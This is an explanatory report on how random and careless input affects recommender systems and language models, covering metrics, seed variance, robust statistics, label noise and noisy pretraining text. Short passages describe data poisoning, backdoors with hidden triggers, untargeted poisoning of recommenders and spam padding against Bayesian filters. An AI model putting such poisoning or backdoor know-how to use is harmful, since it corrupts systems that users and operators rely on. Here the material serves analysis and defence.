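# Untargeted noise and data dilution in large recommender and learning systems

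## How these systems learn from mass input, and how a change in them is measured

A recommender system chooses which films, songs, products or posts to show each user, and in what order. A language model predicts text and, after further training, answers questions and follows instructions. The behaviour of both comes more from records of what very large numbers of people have clicked, watched, rated and written than from rules that engineers write. Much of that input is poor, because people tap the wrong button, leave a video running in an empty room, lend their account to a child, post jokes as facts, or lie on purpose.

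Whether such input matters in bulk depends on how it changes a system's aggregate behaviour, meaning what the system does on average over its ordinary users or inputs, rather than its response to one rare input or its output for one user. The concern is mainly with untargeted input, which nobody chose in order to produce a particular output for a particular item, user or prompt. The simplest case is random noise, such as clicks or strings of words drawn without regard to the truth or to what anyone else contributes. Errors can also push a system in the same direction, as when thousands of people misread the same headline, and such input is directed even if nobody planned it. The operator of a system with a billion users may hope that dilution, the weakening of an input's effect as the amount of other data grows, will make the effect of all this input negligible.

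### From ratings and clicks to a ranked list

Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user from the recorded behaviour of other users. The record may contain ratings or implicit feedback, meaning clicks, views and plays that the system treats as signs of preference. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into those that search the record directly for similar users and those that first fit a model to it. In a small example that illustrates both, four people have rated two westerns and two musicals from 1 to 5, and Ana has yet to see one of each.

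| | Western A | Western B | Musical A | Musical B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | – | 1 | – |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cem | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Dora | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The similar-user method compares Ana with the others on the films she has rated. Her ratings differ from Ben's by 1 star on average, from Dora's by 3 and from Cem's by 4, so Ben is her nearest neighbour. The system predicts that she will rate Western B 5 and Musical B 1, as Ben did, and lists Western B first. Real systems use many neighbours and give the closer ones more weight.

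Matrix factorisation gets to a ranking by another route. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe each item i by a short list of numbers qᵢ and each user u by a list pᵤ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is

r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ·pᵤ

where μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far the item tends to stand above or below that average, bᵤ is how generous or severe the user is, and the dot product qᵢ·pᵤ is large when the user's tastes match the item's traits. The system finds these numbers by minimising the squared error on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values that keeps it from fitting every quirk in the data.

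In the example, one number per film and per person is enough, and the b terms can stay at zero. The average rating is 3. If each western has a factor of +1 and each musical −1, Ana's ratings fit a taste of +2, Ben's fit +1.5, and Cem's and Dora's each fit −1.5. Ana's predicted rating is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for Western B and 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1 for Musical B. In practice, the system also works out the film factors, without being given genre labels.

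The effect of one bad input depends on the method as well as on the amount of other data. Suppose Ben mistakenly gives Musical B five stars instead of one. The nearest-neighbour method copies the error directly into Ana's predictions, so her two unseen films tie at 5. In the factor model, Ben's taste value drops from 1.5 to 0.5, but the factor for Musical B also depends on Cem's and Dora's ratings, so one round of refitting (with the average held at 3) moves it only from −1 to about −0.74. Ana's predicted rating for Musical B rises from 1 to about 1.5, and Western B still ranks first.

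Implicit feedback includes no explicit ratings, and a play may mean that the listener liked the track or was asleep. Koren and colleagues therefore attach a confidence weight to each observation, so that a repeated action counts for more than a single one. They suggest the same weighting for ratings that heavy advertising or hostile users may have skewed.

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for 1.2 billion members. The system collects candidate posts from several sources, and a ranking model estimates how likely the member is to like, comment on or share each post, or to dwell on it beyond a set time. The system ranks the posts by a weighted combination of these estimates, subject to some final business rules. The engineers train the model on posts that members have seen, labelled with what the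 members did, and keep a random tenth of the posts that drew no click. LinkedIn updates its ranking models every day.

A stray click can enter such a system at several points. It becomes part of the member's history, and the model uses up to 1,000 recent posts from that history to rank the next ones. It may add to the post's popularity figures, which remain crucial and improved the model's accuracy measure for long dwell by 2.5%. It can also become a training example that changes the parameters shared by all members. The most active members dominate each day's data, although Hertel and colleagues have so far seen no evidence that this harms ranking for people who visit less often.

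### From web text to an answer

A language model starts as a large set of numerical parameters with random values. In pretraining, developers feed it text, much of it from the web, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, style and much else. The training objective does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, so the model also learns to predict false sentences that occur often.

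Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers then commonly adjust the model using human feedback. In one standard procedure, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A thousand careless judgements are a negligible share of a pretraining corpus but can be a large share of a feedback dataset.

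Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system searches the web or a document store at answer time and adds what it finds to the model's input without changing the parameters. A false page retrieved this way can spoil the answers to questions whose search returns it, until the page disappears or drops out of the results. If the page was in the training data, however, it has already changed the parameters, and deleting it from the web does not affect them until the developers train the model again. Nguyen and colleagues make the same distinction for recommenders. Tampering with a shopper's browsing history affects what that shopper sees in the current session, whereas fraudulent purchase records in the training data can shift recommendations for many users over a long period.

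### Poisoning and accident

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful data where a system will learn from it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts such attacks by what they do to the trained model. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases, in a recommender usually to promote one product or demote a rival's. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger, such as a small patch on an image. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything.

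The aim of spoiling all recommendations is the closest to the question of aggregate behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls such attempts "system degradation" or "untargeted" attacks. "Untargeted" refers to the attacker's goal, and the data can still be very carefully made. In the paper's formal version, the attacker trains the recommender, or a stand-in for it, on the real data plus some fake data, measures the damage, revises the fake data and repeats. Success with such data at a given share of the training set is poor evidence that random clicks at the same share would do the same. NIST's account of the simplest attack, which just gives training examples wrong labels, suggests they might not, since degrading a model this way may take a large percentage of poisoned samples.

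A training algorithm cannot detect intent, so a random click made out of boredom has the same effect as one made in protest. The effect does depend on whether the errors point in a common direction and whether someone tailored them to the system.

NIST also observes that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy scores, because the drop is large. Backdoors and targeted attacks change those scores much less, so what an experiment can detect depends partly on which measure it uses.

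### The measures

The basic measure of a language model is its loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 ≈ 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The test text has to be clean because a model trained on gibberish gets better at predicting gibberish, which would lower its loss on a test set with the same contamination and hide part of the damage.

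Attack success rate applies to backdoors and other attacks with a defined goal. It is the share of relevant test inputs, such as prompts containing the trigger, on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The figure means little unless it is compared with how often an uncontaminated model does the same thing by chance. A backdoor attack can have a success rate near 100% without changing the model's perplexity on clean text.

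The corresponding measure for recommenders is prediction shift, which is the average across users of an item's new predicted rating minus its old one. An attack that promotes a single product should produce a clearly positive shift. With untargeted input, many predictions can change while the upward and downward shifts cancel out across the catalogue, so the average absolute shift is a better measure.

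Users see a list, so evaluators usually hide some items that each user went on to choose and check whether the system ranks them near the top. Recall in the top k is the fraction of the hidden items that appear in the first k places. With one hidden item per user, it equals the hit rate, the share of users whose hidden item appears in those places. Mean reciprocal rank also accounts for the item's exact position. An item in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2, and in tenth place 1/10, and the measure averages these scores.

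All of these scores compare one system's output with the truth. Comparing two systems requires a measure of how much their lists overlap. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) uses two such measures. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that two top-k lists share by the number that appear in either, regardless of order. Two top-10 lists with eight items in common therefore score 8/12, or 0.67. Rank-biased overlap accounts for order. For every depth d, it computes the share of common items among the first d places of both lists. It then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a constant factor p at each step down, so disagreement near the top lowers the score most. Both measures equal 1 for identical lists.

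### The clean twin and the smallest effect anyone can see

Researchers usually measure the effect of contamination by comparing the contaminated model with a clean twin, a model trained in the same way without the contamination. Without that comparison, a perplexity of 12 doesn't show whether the contamination changed the model. The experimenter sets the contamination share, ε, which is the fraction of the training data that is noise or poison, and attributes any difference between the twins to it. However, the noise also changes the rest of the training. If it replaces clean data, the contaminated model has less to learn from. If it is added to the clean data, the model must either train for longer or see less of the clean text. Careful studies state which method they used. Outsiders can rarely build a clean twin of a deployed system, so they have to audit its outputs instead.

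The harder problem is that two models trained on the same clean data differ from each other. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a project on fine-tuning, compares repeating a run with different seeds to measuring the same object twice to learn a ruler's precision. It found that the spread between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar benchmark reports usually include.

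The spread between training runs depends on the measure. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three pretraining runs that differed only in seed averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. On a test of grammar, however, the same baseline spread over 1.6 points, and the measured effect of the treatment under study ran from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed, so a single pair of runs could have shown either a loss or a gain. Scores can vary more among fine-tuned models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 over five seeds on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein trained 45 new language models, nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found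 that the course of training was highly consistent overall but had some outliers, so a single contaminated model that performs badly might be an outlier too.

Seed variation determines the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect. If researchers train n clean models and n contaminated ones, and the scores within each group have standard deviation s, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, and somewhat more when n is small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts s at about 0.0082 in loss for a model of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. With five runs per group, researchers can detect a change in loss of roughly 0.015, or 1.5% in perplexity. With one run per group, they can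 detect a change of about 0.03, but only if someone has already measured s. Halving the detection threshold takes four times as many runs. If an experiment finds no effect, any effect is probably smaller than its threshold.

Giving both twins the same seed helps less than one would hope. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also varied the two sources of randomness separately. New starting values alone gave a standard deviation of 0.0076 and a new data order alone gave 0.0072, each nearly as much as both together. A small disturbance is enough to change the course of training, and adding noise to the data is itself a disturbance. The contaminated twin therefore diverges from the clean one much as a reseeded model would, even if the noise does no harm.

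In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of a billion parameters, ten differing in starting values and ten in data order. Across benchmarks, the variation in a score over the last checkpoints (saved states) of a single run closely tracked the variation between runs, with R² of 0.82 and 0.86. A researcher who can afford only one run can therefore roughly estimate how noisy a test is, which matters most for large models because few can afford to train them repeatedly. *Signal and Noise* also recommends perplexity over accuracy, since it tends to separate good models from bad ones with less noise. Accuracy is especially coarse on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that on a test of 30 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points.

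### A still average over moving parts

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 990 on ordinary subjects and 10 on a rare disease. A clean model and an otherwise identical contaminated model answer them as follows.

| | Questions | Clean twin correct | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Contaminated model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subjects | 990 | 891 | 40 | 48 | 899 |
| Rare disease | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
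| All | 1,000 | 900 | 48 | 48 | 900 |

Accuracy is 90.0% in both cases, but 96 answers have changed between right and wrong, and the model has become useless on the rare disease. Even if the ordinary answers had not improved, total accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 points, which is easy to mistake for random variation between seeds. A claim that noise "has no effect" on average accuracy may therefore be true even when the model has become much worse for people with the disease.

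Recommenders show the same pattern. Oh and colleagues trained pairs of models with the seed and all other randomness fixed, changing one randomly chosen interaction in one user's data. They did this for four types of model and four datasets, the largest with about 1.3 million interactions. Average accuracy barely changed. For an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for sequences, mean reciprocal rank went from 0.8250 to 0.8241 and recall in the top ten from 0.8976 to 0.8968. The recommendation lists changed more. On a dataset of check-ins at places, rank-biased overlap between the lists before and after deleting one interaction averaged 0.78 for the LSTM and 0.93 for the most stable of the four models, and the changes reached users who had no connection with the altered record. Oh and colleagues attribute this to one altered batch shifting the parameters slightly, so that every later update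 starts from a slightly different point and the differences build up. Training rewards the model for ranking the user's actual next item high but only loosely determines the order of everything else, so that order can change without reducing accuracy.

It is hard to tell how drastic a change 0.78 represents. Oh and colleagues give about 0.5 as the score for two randomly shuffled lists, which fits a measure that weights all depths equally. With the p of 0.9 that they recommend, two shuffled lists of several thousand places would score close to zero. They also did not compare clean models trained with different seeds, so deleting the click may have changed the lists no more than reshuffling the data would have. The experiment shows that individual lists are fragile, but it gives no evidence that one random click makes recommendations worse on average.

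Some users' recommendations can be more fragile than others'. When Oh and colleagues deleted the interaction chosen to cause the most disruption, top-ten lists changed more for users whose recommendations were already poor. An average over all users would have hidden this difference too.

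## When random input cancels out and when it does not

The usual reason for expecting careless and accidental input to do little harm in bulk is the dilution argument. It has four premises:

1. Untargeted inputs have no direction in common, so they cancel each other out.
2. They are a small share of the data, and their effect is at most proportionate to that share.
3. The system does not amplify whatever remains.
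4. Filters remove much of the bad input before the system learns from it.

If all four premises hold, aggregate behaviour is the same as it would be with honest input alone. This conclusion can still hold if a premise fails, since errors that all lean the same way do little harm if they make up one in a million inputs and nothing amplifies them. Cancellation would give the strongest protection, though, because it could work even when noise outnumbers honest input.

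### Three meanings of "untargeted"

People call input untargeted when the contributor has no specific aim, when the content is random, or when nobody has coordinated the contributors. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

| | No specific aim | Random content | No coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters agree to give every film one star | Yes | No | No |
| A spam gang pads its messages with random words to get past a filter | No | Yes | No |
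| Fans who have never met each give a singer's new song five stars | No | No | Yes |

Input that is untargeted, uncoordinated or random in content does not necessarily cancel out. Protesters who give every film a low rating single out no film, but they push every average down. Fans who act separately can still all push the same song up. Random content can also pull a system in one direction, because it has an average of its own.

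### What noise does to an average

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber studied a simple model of contaminated data:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution of the honest data, Q is the distribution of the noise, and ε is the contamination share. If the honest data average μ_P and the noise averages μ_Q, the mixture averages (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_Q. Subtracting μ_P gives the shift that the noise causes:

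ε(μ_Q − μ_P)

Suppose a film's honest ratings average 3.5 stars, and 5% of all its ratings come from people who pick a number from 1 to 5 at random. Random ratings average 3, so they shift the film's average by 0.05 × (3 − 3.5) = −0.025, to 3.475. If the same 5% all give one star, they shift it by 0.05 × (1 − 3.5) = −0.125, to 3.375. The random ratings move the average only one-fifth as much, but they don't cancel completely, because their high and low values balance around 3 instead of the honest average of 3.5.

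Huber's best-known result avoids this problem by assuming symmetric noise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) recounts that he proved his estimator optimal under that assumption. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) objects that the model makes sense only if the noise is symmetric, when the goal is to estimate the centre of the honest data.

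More contributors do not remove the shift. Let the film's honest ratings be 10% one star, 10% two, 20% three, 40% four and 20% five, which gives an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation σ of about 1.2. With n independent ratings, chance moves the average by about σ/√n. That is 0.12 for 100 ratings, enough to hide a shift of 0.025. For a million ratings it is 0.0012, and the shift is about 20 times larger. The expected squared error has two parts, roughly

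σ²/n + ε²(μ_Q − μ_P)²

The first part is the variance, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the squared bias, which does not contain n. A bigger platform has less bias only if honest input grows faster than noise, so that ε falls.

The variance of an average over n people shrinks in proportion to 1/n only when their errors are independent. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, perhaps because everyone saw the same misleading headline, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With a correlation of 0.01, an average over millions of people is no more precise than an average over 100 independent ones.

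A recommender may need only the order of the films, not their exact averages. If uniform random ratings make up the same share of every film's ratings, they pull every average towards 3 by the same proportion and the order stays the same. In practice, the shares can differ widely. Suppose each film receives 100 random ratings. A hit with 100,000 honest ratings averaging 4.0 stays at 4.0, while an obscure film with 200 honest ratings averaging 4.2 drops to 3.8 and falls behind the hit.

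### Means, medians and breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can make it useless. *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* explains that the mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one sufficiently large value can move the mean past any limit. This breakdown point approaches zero as the dataset grows. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) describes as the highest possible for any estimate that shifts with the data when every value shifts by the same amount.

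Star ratings have a fixed range, which limits how far any one rating can move an average. Play counts and viewing times may have no such limit, so a single faulty device could badly distort an average unless the operator caps its contribution.

In the example above, the median rating stays at 4 when 5% of the ratings are malicious single stars, and drops to 3 only when they exceed a sixth of the total. This protection depends on how the honest ratings are distributed. If 49% of them were three stars or lower, about 2% of malicious one-star ratings would lower the median by a full star. In general, the median also keeps some bias. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds its squared error under Huber contamination by a constant times σ²(1/n + ε²) when ε is below 1/5. As with the mean, more data reduces only the first term.

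### The same formula for a trained model

Training a model resembles taking an average, because each example pushes the parameters in some direction and training stops making progress where the pushes balance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, work out what happens to that balance in Huber's model. If the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum at the parameters θ₀, a small contamination share moves the minimum by approximately

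−εH⁻¹g

where g is the average gradient of the noise at θ₀ and H measures how sharply the clean loss curves there. This is again the contamination share times an average direction. The noise cancels to this order only if its average push at the clean solution is zero.

The formula also bears on the premise that the effect is at most proportionate. The loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a shift proportional to ε raises the loss on clean data only in proportion to ε², and doubling a small amount of noise would quadruple a very small harm. But when Halder and colleagues trained language models on corrupted text, the harm grew as a non-integer power of ε. They prove that smooth training around such a minimum cannot produce a non-integer power, so at least one of the assumptions fails in practice. The harm may still be small. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), who also use Huber's model, found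 in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* that random text raised loss by much less than its share of the corpus.

### When the best guess survives

A system that picks the most likely answer can be harder to move than an average, because its output changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one. If half the labels in a ten-class image set are replaced with labels drawn at random from all ten classes, about a tenth of the replacements will be right. About 55% of the images in each class then have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 5%, so the right label is still the most common.

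Noise of this kind is symmetric, meaning a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain neural networks, without any correction for the noise, reach the best achievable accuracy as the data grow without limit, provided that fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, at which point each label is equally likely whatever the true class, so the labels carry no information.

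With limited data, noise has a cost even when it cancels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the relation for two classes. If a share η of the labels flips at random, a classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R

If each label is flipped at random with probability η below 1/2, the better of two classifiers still disagrees with the labels less often, so the noise preserves their order. But at η = 0.4, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 15% disagree with the labels 41% and 43% of the time, which shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 2. The amount of data that guarantees a good choice grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², a 25-fold increase in this case.

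*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested how much random labelling a network could withstand by adding randomly labelled images to the training set while keeping every correctly labelled one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one still classified 91% of test images correctly. Only about 11 of every 101 training labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for every clean one.

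One explanation for why networks can learn despite random labels is close to the cancellation premise. Training averages the parameter changes computed from each example in a batch. The changes from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

The networks also needed enough clean examples. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Rolnick and colleagues added noise without removing clean data, so their results are weak evidence about a system where noise replaces honest input. They found that losing correct examples did more harm than adding false ones.

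Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, repeated the test with newer models and got mixed results. With as many wrong labels as right ones, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.5% to 45.9% on a 100-class part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, which Peng and Jin attribute to the extra training the noisy runs received. They conclude that enough correct data can overwhelm the noise. But the full ImageNet also has ten times as many classes, which makes each particular wrong label rarer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity.

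Choosing the best guess protects a system against random noise, but not all systems do this. Peng and Jin also trained image generators that draw a picture for a requested class. With half the labels wrong, the share of pictures that matched the request fell from 94% to 41%. A generator learns the proportions in its data, so if half the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, half the pictures it draws for "cat" should too. The same reasoning fits their language model, whose loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59 when half the target tokens were random. Halving the probability of every correct token would add ln 2, or 0.69, which is nearly all of the increase.

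### Errors that lean the same way

Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise that favoured some wrong classes over others. With 20 noisy labels for every clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one, and then collapsed.

Fewer label errors are needed to change the best guess in ambiguous cases. Suppose 60% of the emails of a certain kind are spam, so "spam" is the best guess for all of them. If users mislabel 30% of the spam and 30% of the legitimate mail, the recorded share of spam is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%, and the best guess is unchanged. If they instead miss 30% of the spam but wrongly report only 10% of the legitimate mail, they make fewer mistakes in total, but the recorded share of spam is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%. A filter trained on these labels lets all emails of this kind through.

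Priebe and colleagues cite a formula for the general two-class case. If the two error rates are α and β, lopsided noise can multiply the error rate of the best possible classifier by as much as

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β))

For rates of 10% and 30%, the factor is 2. If the classes are so distinct that a perfect classifier exists, there is no error to multiply and the noise does no lasting harm. With more classes, errors in a common direction reduce how much noise a network can withstand. If every wrong label is the next class on a list of ten, the limit falls from 90% to 50%.

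An adversary who can also choose which examples to corrupt needs to corrupt far fewer. Diochnos uses a simple construction to present a proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. Suppose a classifier must be wrong less than 10% of the time, and two candidate rules differ on only one kind of case, which makes up 10% of honest data. The adversary controls one example in eleven and always submits that kind of case with the wrong label. Honest examples of that case make up 10/11 × 10% of all the data, or one in eleven. The two labels are therefore equally common for that case, so no algorithm can tell which rule is true, however much data it sees.

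People's errors can be lopsided without any such plan. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) pointed out that researchers had verified earlier findings on noisy labels only with artificial noise in controlled settings. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images, with three workers for each image in the ten-class set. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time. If the workers had erred independently and chosen wrong labels at random, a majority vote would have left about 6% of the images mislabelled. It left 9%, because different people tended to mislabel the same images and confuse the same categories, such as trucks and cars.

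In the 100-class set, one worker labelled each image and 40% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one. The workers had no contact with each other and no aim beyond getting paid, yet a model that learned the most common answer would get all three classes wrong. More labels from similar workers would only increase its confidence in the wrong answers.

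Studies disagree on whether human labelling errors generally do more harm than random ones. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) cites findings that models do substantially worse with human errors, and *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) found the same for aerial and satellite images. In *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a study of text classification, models generalised much better with real errors than with random ones at the same rate. Human errors are sometimes less harmful, possibly because a label from a neighbouring category still gives the model useful information, at least while the true label remains the most common.

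### Random words against spam filters

In the early 2000s, spammers tried to get past Bayesian spam filters by padding their messages with random words to outweigh the suspicious ones. Such a filter learns how often each word appears in a user's spam and in their legitimate mail, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new message. When a user marked a padded message as spam, the filter also learned from the random words, which might have distorted its counts.

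John Graham-Cumming tested padding on the POPFile spam filter and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. His Virus Bulletin article *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) separates passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback, from active ones, in which the spammer learns which messages arrived. Passive padding with random words failed, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The active attack worked but required sending 10,000 messages to a single user, which made it impractical.

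Random words added to spam could even help the filter. In the mailing-list post *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, Zdziarski (2004) explained that newer filters give little weight to an unfamiliar word until they have learned that it appears mostly in spam. The added words then count as evidence that a message is spam. He added that the trick still worked on badly written filters.

Common words did more damage. In tests from the same year, training a filter on spam padded with everyday English cut its precision (the share of messages labeled spam that were spam) from 84% to 67% in one case and from 94% to 84% in another. Everyday words also appear in legitimate mail, so the filter began to treat ordinary messages as suspicious.

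Rolnick and colleagues saw a similar difference with images. When they added randomly labeled pictures of pure static to the training data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall. Randomly labeled photographs from a related collection did about half as much harm as randomly labeled photographs from CIFAR-10 itself. A model can more easily separate noise from genuine input when the two look nothing alike, so randomness is only part of the reason such noise does little harm.

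### Random clickers, stray taps and friendly sentences

Suppose a million people each click on one item picked at random from a catalogue of 100,000. Every item gains about 10 clicks, give or take 3. Items with thousands of real clicks keep their order unless they were almost tied, but the order of items with only two or three real clicks now depends largely on the random ones. If ten million people do this, each item gains about 100 clicks, give or take 10. The variation is smaller relative to the average but larger in absolute terms, so the noise can reorder items whose real counts were further apart.

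Accidental taps are rarely spread over a whole catalogue, because people can tap only what is on the screen. Suppose 4.0% of viewers choose item A when it is in the top position and 4.5% choose item B when it is there, so B is the better choice. A is currently at the top, and 1% of viewers tap the top position by accident, so A records about 5%. If the system compares that with a figure for B that contains no accidental taps, it keeps A at the top, where the accidents continue. The errors are unintentional, but they all favour A, and a larger audience makes the wrong ranking look more certain. If the accidental taps were spread evenly over ten positions, each item would gain 0.1 percentage points and B would still score higher.

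Finally, a million unconnected people might each post one sincere, friendly sentence about sharks, without thinking about language models. If a training corpus of 10 billion sentences already has 3 million about sharks, 40% of them friendly, the new sentences make up 0.01% of the corpus, too little for a test of average quality to detect. But they make up a quarter of the sentences about sharks, and they raise the friendly share of those from 40% to 55%. A model that reproduced the proportions in its data would become somewhat friendlier about sharks, and one that always gave the majority view would change to the friendly view.

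## Random text in language-model training

Web crawls collect pages decoded with the wrong character set, text garbled by anti-crawling measures, and gibberish from abandoned sites. Filters remove much of it, but cleaning an entire crawl is expensive and some always gets through. Because this text has so little to do with the rest of the corpus, the dilution argument should be most likely to hold here.

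### A corpus that is one-fifth gibberish

Ru and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The clean data were OpenWebText, a filtered collection of about 18 million web documents, or 8 billion tokens. They made the noise by drawing tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, then making roughly 100 of them more frequent, because the garbled pages they had collected had similar peaks in token frequency. They trained four models, with 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% noise, and tested all of them on clean text.

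At 5% noise, the loss was about 0.2% higher than that of an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, and at 20% noise it was about 1% higher. These percentages slightly understate the damage. If the clean loss is 2.9, a 1% rise is 0.029, which raises perplexity by about 3%, and a 0.2% rise raises it by about 0.6%. Even so, the model trained with one token in five drawn at random was almost as good as the clean one, and its loss kept falling with further training.

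Each noise level had only one run, so the smaller of these effects could be seed variation. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, found a standard deviation of 0.001 in loss over three clean runs of a 160-million-parameter model. If the GPT-2 runs varied as little, comparing two single runs could reliably detect a difference of about 0.004 or more. The rise of 0.006 at 5% noise is just above that threshold, and the rise at 20% is well above it.

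Ru and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter model with 5% noise. After 10,000 steps, its loss was 3.06, against 3.04 for the same model trained without noise. The losses were 2.92 and 2.89 after 50,000 steps, and 2.83 and 2.82 after 100,000. These gaps are 0.4% to 1% of the loss, somewhat more than in the small model, although rounding to two decimals makes the last one very uncertain.

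Ru and colleagues warn in their abstract that random noise may harm performance on practical tasks, but their evidence comes from Gaussian noise, in which the token numbers follow a narrow bell curve, rather than from uniform noise. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal features for four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. With a linear classifier, the model trained with 20% uniform noise averaged 71.26%, the model trained with 5% Gaussian noise 69.78%, and an otherwise identical model trained without noise 71.16%. More than half of the Gaussian model's deficit came from one task. With a small neural network as the classifier, the Gaussian model scored 71.08% and the clean model 71.02%, so the useful information was probably still in the Gaussian model's features but harder for a linear classifier to extract.

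On text from Wikipedia and arXiv, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than an otherwise identical model trained without it. Ru and colleagues suggest that noise may make models more robust, but confirming this would require repeated runs.

### Why gibberish and prose hardly compete

After a string of unrelated symbols, a language model's best prediction is that anything could follow, and learning this need not change what it predicts after "The cat sat on the". Ru and colleagues turn this into an assumption that no context occurs in both the clean text and the noise. The training loss then splits into two parts,

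(1 − ε) × loss on clean text + ε × loss on noise

and a model with unlimited capacity could minimise both at once. Noise does harm only if the model gives up some accuracy on clean text to fit the noise better.

Whether that trade lowers the training loss depends on its terms. Let p_c be the typical probability that the model gives to the right token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that each unit of probability gained on noise costs k units on clean text. For small changes, the trade pays only if

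ε p_c > (1 − ε) k p_n

A clean loss of 2.9 corresponds to a p_c of about 5.5%, and for uniform noise p_n is about 1 in 50,000. At 5% noise, the trade no longer lowers the total loss once k exceeds about 145. Ru and colleagues argue that k is large for random text because a model that already treats all tokens as equally likely can barely improve further. In their runs, k was much greater than 1 and the loss on the noise fell very slowly.

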